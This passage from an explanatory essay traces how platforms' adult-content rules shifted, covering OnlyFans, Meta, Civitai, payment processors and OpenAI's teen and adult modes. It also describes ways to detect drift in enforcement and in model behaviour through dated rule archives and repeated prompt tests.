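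On 19 August 2021 OnlyFans announced a similar rule, which would ban sexually explicit content from October but still allow nudity. Its founder, Tim Stokely, blamed banks that were rejecting the site's transfers. Creators protested, and on 25 August OnlyFans suspended the plan, saying it had secured the assurances it needed. The ban never took effect, so comparing the rules in force that spring with those in force that winter would not reveal it.

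In 2024, X wrote into its rules that users may post consensual nudity and sexual behaviour, including AI-generated material, if they label it. The platform had already tolerated pornography for years as Twitter, so the change gave creators some certainty but little new freedom.

### App stores, payment companies and law

Apple bans apps that people use mainly for pornography, but an app built around users' posts may show some adult material if it hides that material by default. This gives Apple a lot of discretion. Mullenweg suspected that Twitter and Reddit were too big for Apple to remove. X stayed in the App Store in January 2026, while Grok was posting millions of sexualised images. That's only one case, but a small platform would be unwise to count on the same treatment.

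OnlyFans sold pornography through its website, so it could operate without an app store. But it needed banks to collect money from subscribers and pay creators. The comparison with Tumblr suggests that a company is most exposed to whichever outside firm it can't replace.

Payment companies sometimes make sensible demands. From October 2021 Mastercard required banks to certify that the adult sites they served checked the age and identity of everyone shown and had documented consent. Stokely said that OnlyFans already complied and that these rules hadn't caused its ban. Rules like Mastercard's address the harm directly, while a bank that refuses all pornography also cuts off people who make it willingly.

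Civitai, a site where people share AI image models and the pictures they make with them, lost its card processor in May 2025 because the processor was unwilling to support a site that allowed explicit AI-generated images. The same month, Civitai banned models and pictures depicting real people, clothed or not, and said that the payment firms it was negotiating with required this. It continued to allow explicit pictures of imaginary adults.

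A complaint about explicit images therefore led Civitai to adopt something close to a consent rule, which it should have had much earlier. The ban also covers harmless portraits of actors, but losing those matters much less than preventing fake nudes. Payment pressure may not have been the only cause, because the Take It Down Act became law that same week.

Two months later the game stores Steam and itch.io removed or hid adult games under similar pressure. itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including ones nobody had complained about. Mastercard said it hadn't evaluated any game, but Valve, which owns Steam, said payment processors had cited Mastercard's rules. Developers whose games disappeared had no obvious place to appeal.

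Laws on adult content have mostly set age limits. Since July 2025 the UK has required sites that carry pornography to check users' ages, and a month earlier the US Supreme Court upheld a similar law in Texas. Both laws still let adults watch pornography. The First Amendment would make it hard for American legislators to ban it outright, but Apple and Mastercard are private companies and can refuse business that the law allows.

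### Meta's rule before and after May 2025

Meta publishes old versions of its nudity rule with the additions and deletions marked, so changes are unusually easy to track. In May 2025 it replaced "uncovered" nipples with "visible" ones, which could forbid a nipple that shows through thin, wet fabric. The older text let anyone aged 16 or over see nudity behind see-through clothing. The newer text limits this to adults and to "certain instances", without explaining which. Genitals under a digital overlay now also count as visible, so pixelation is less useful for complying with the rule.

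The same revision changed much more than the wording about nipples.

| Image | Before May 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kissing with visible tongue; erotic dancing | 16 and over | 18 and over |
| Nudity in pictures of famine or war crimes | Everyone | 18 and over, behind a label |
| A digital drawing of intercourse in a discussion of sexual health | Everyone | 18 and over, behind a label |
| Implied sex in a "sexual wellness" context | Everyone, behind a label | No named exception |
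| A close-up of bare buttocks edited onto a public figure | Allowed | No exception |
| Bondage with sexual indicators | Not named | Removed |

Raising the age limit to 18 at least made Meta's wording accurate, since the older version referred to "adults, ages 16 and older". The limit on health drawings is the hardest to defend, because sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds are an obvious audience for sex education, and Meta now hides a diagram of intercourse from them even when a health service posts it. The public figure exception was strange because it permitted a kind of fake nude, and Meta was right to drop it.

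All these changes made the rule stricter. Yet Meta had loosened its automated enforcement four months earlier, and Instagram moderated far less content in the EU that year, according to the Danish count cited above. That count covers all kinds of content, so the trend for nudity may have been different. But Meta could forbid more kinds of nude images and still remove a smaller share of the forbidden ones.

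Comparing versions can also mislead. The May 2025 text banned "upskirt imagery", but the current nudity rule doesn't mention it. Meta almost certainly hasn't decided to allow such pictures, and probably moved the ban to another policy, such as the one on sexual exploitation. A reader who followed only the nudity rule would mistake this for a loosening.

### OpenAI's adult mode and its teen version

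In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults starting in December. According to Nolan's *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025), OpenAI was already facing scrutiny over how its chatbot could affect users. The company missed the December date and then retreated from the plan.

Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was still studying an adult-content option for ChatGPT but had set no launch date after repeated delays. Eleven months after Altman's announcement, the existing restrictions still applied to adults who asked for erotica.

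An adult mode requires some way to tell adults from teenagers. OpenAI (2025) described a system that would predict whether a user is under 18. It sends users it identifies as minors to a more protected version of ChatGPT, which reduces graphic content and sexual or romantic roleplay. If the system isn't confident, OpenAI plans to use the protected version and let adults prove their age.

Even an accurate system will put many adults in the wrong version. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the system recognises 90% of these teenagers but mistakes 5% of the adults for teenagers. It would put 90 teenagers and 45 adults in the protected version, so a third of that group would be adults. The other 10 teenagers would get the adult version. A 19-year-old nursing student who often asks for homework help could easily be one of the 45 adults. If ChatGPT then refused her picture, no rule would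 have changed, and the model might be correctly following its instructions for teenagers.

OpenAI turned the protected version into a product, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026. The company said it would try to enrol all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). The product tightens limits on explicit sexual content, violence, self-harm and eating disorders for users aged 13 to 17, and bars the chatbot from suggesting that it has personal feelings for them.

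Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, called the launch an admission that OpenAI can switch off harmful features but chooses to leave them on for adults. This complaint is fair when applied to a chatbot that pretends to have feelings, but much weaker for sexual content, because an adult can reasonably want a story that a company should keep from a 13-year-old.

A more practical objection is that the protections may not work. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens, found that it failed in five key areas, and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reported that the guardrails weren't working as OpenAI had promised. Common Sense Media assessed the product as a whole,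 so its verdict doesn't give a failure rate for sexual content.

Altman had presented age checks as a way to give adults more freedom, but for erotica OpenAI has so far used them only to restrict teenagers.

### When a new model behaves differently

The limits OpenAI trains into a model can shift with each new version. OpenAI's August safety document, *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives the share of answers that stayed within the rules in deliberately difficult conversations. The table converts those scores into failure rates for sexual content.

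| Model | General test | Under-18 test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 11.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 16.4% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The May update cut failures on the general test from 16.4% to 1.1%, though the model name shown in ChatGPT stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol then did significantly worse than the June update on that test but slightly better on the under-18 test, so it was not uniformly laxer. OpenAI's notes on the Model Spec list no change to the erotica rule that would explain these swings.

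The model had become looser, but users may not have noticed the difference. OpenAI ran these tests without the filters it uses outside the model, and it added a filter to keep Sol's graphic erotica from reaching people.

A model can change like this because training adjusts a huge set of numbers inside it, and the same numbers affect many kinds of answer. Unlike a human reviewer, the model doesn't look up the rule in a manual. Suppose OpenAI rewards a new model for answering harmless questions about sex and health more often. The model may also become more likely to continue a flirtatious story, because the two requests use similar words. Unless the training includes enough examples of declining the story, the boundary between what the model accepts and declines shifts without anyone having chosen the change.

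Retraining a classifier can also make a platform stricter, even if its rule and threshold stay the same. If the old version gave a nursing photograph a score of 0.45 and the new one gives it 0.55, a platform that removes everything above 0.5 will start deleting the photograph.

The most striking example would be GPT-6 Luna, which reportedly scored 0.904 on OpenAI's under-18 test for sexual content. The August document confirms the earlier score of 0.984 for GPT-5.6 Luna. If the two tests were the same, the failure rate rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%.

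The August document doesn't give the size of the test, so it's unclear whether chance could explain the gap. With 200 separate conversations per model, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. With 50 per model, the gap would be about one failure against five, which could easily be luck.

The tests may also have differed. OpenAI warns that scores from separate safety documents are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test data change. In August it listed the results for teenagers under "Disallowed Content for Users Under-18". *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 October, has a section on "Safe Completions for Users Under 18" instead, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) used the same heading later that month. "Safe completion" is OpenAI's term for an answer that helps as far as it safely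 can. OpenAI may have changed only the heading, or also what it grades.

The fall is more puzzling because OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the family, applied the limits for under-18s more consistently and also refused fewer harmless requests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company trained the smaller models with similar methods. If Luna did get worse, similar training improved Astra's behaviour with teenagers but worsened Luna's. The reported fall is a good reason to test Luna again with the old conversations, but it isn't yet enough to show that Luna is six times as likely to fail.

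The general test also tells us nothing about over-refusal, because OpenAI counts only forbidden output as a failure.

### Dated rules and repeated tests

An archive of old rules can reveal edits that a company doesn't announce, such as OpenAI's change from "creative" to "artistic". It can also show the order of events. If Civitai's ban on depicting real people had come before its trouble with the card processor, payment pressure couldn't explain the ban. But an archive of public rules won't show changes to Meta's confidential definitions, changes to a classifier's threshold or the training of a new model. Finding those requires testing what a company blocks.

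OpenAI built its general test around cases that its existing models were handling badly, which is sensible for finding problems but can exaggerate progress. Suppose a model fails 100 of 10,000 conversations, partly by bad luck, and those 100 become the test. A later model that fails just as often overall will pass many of them, because most of its failures will be in other conversations. This effect could account for some of the drop from 16.4% to 1.1%, but the drop is probably too large to be only this effect. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing prompts before seeing how any model answers them.

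Model names can also be misleading, because one name can refer to different versions. In August 2026, ChatGPT used new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, while OpenAI's coding tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work product still used the July versions under the same names. Two people who tested "GPT-5.6 Luna" on the same afternoon could correctly report different results.

Running the fifty mastectomy prompts described earlier once a month could detect enforcement drift, provided each run records the product, the model's release date and whether the account is classified as an adult's. If refusals rise sharply while the rule stays the same, that is good evidence of drift, unless the age system has reclassified the account. Running the prompts from a second account with a verified age would show whether reclassification explains the rise.

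Ideally, the tester would also run the old and new models on the same day and have the same people judge the results. But companies retire old models, and then nobody outside the company can run them. The tester should therefore keep every picture and answer as well as the scores, so that someone can grade the old results again if the standard for judging them changes.
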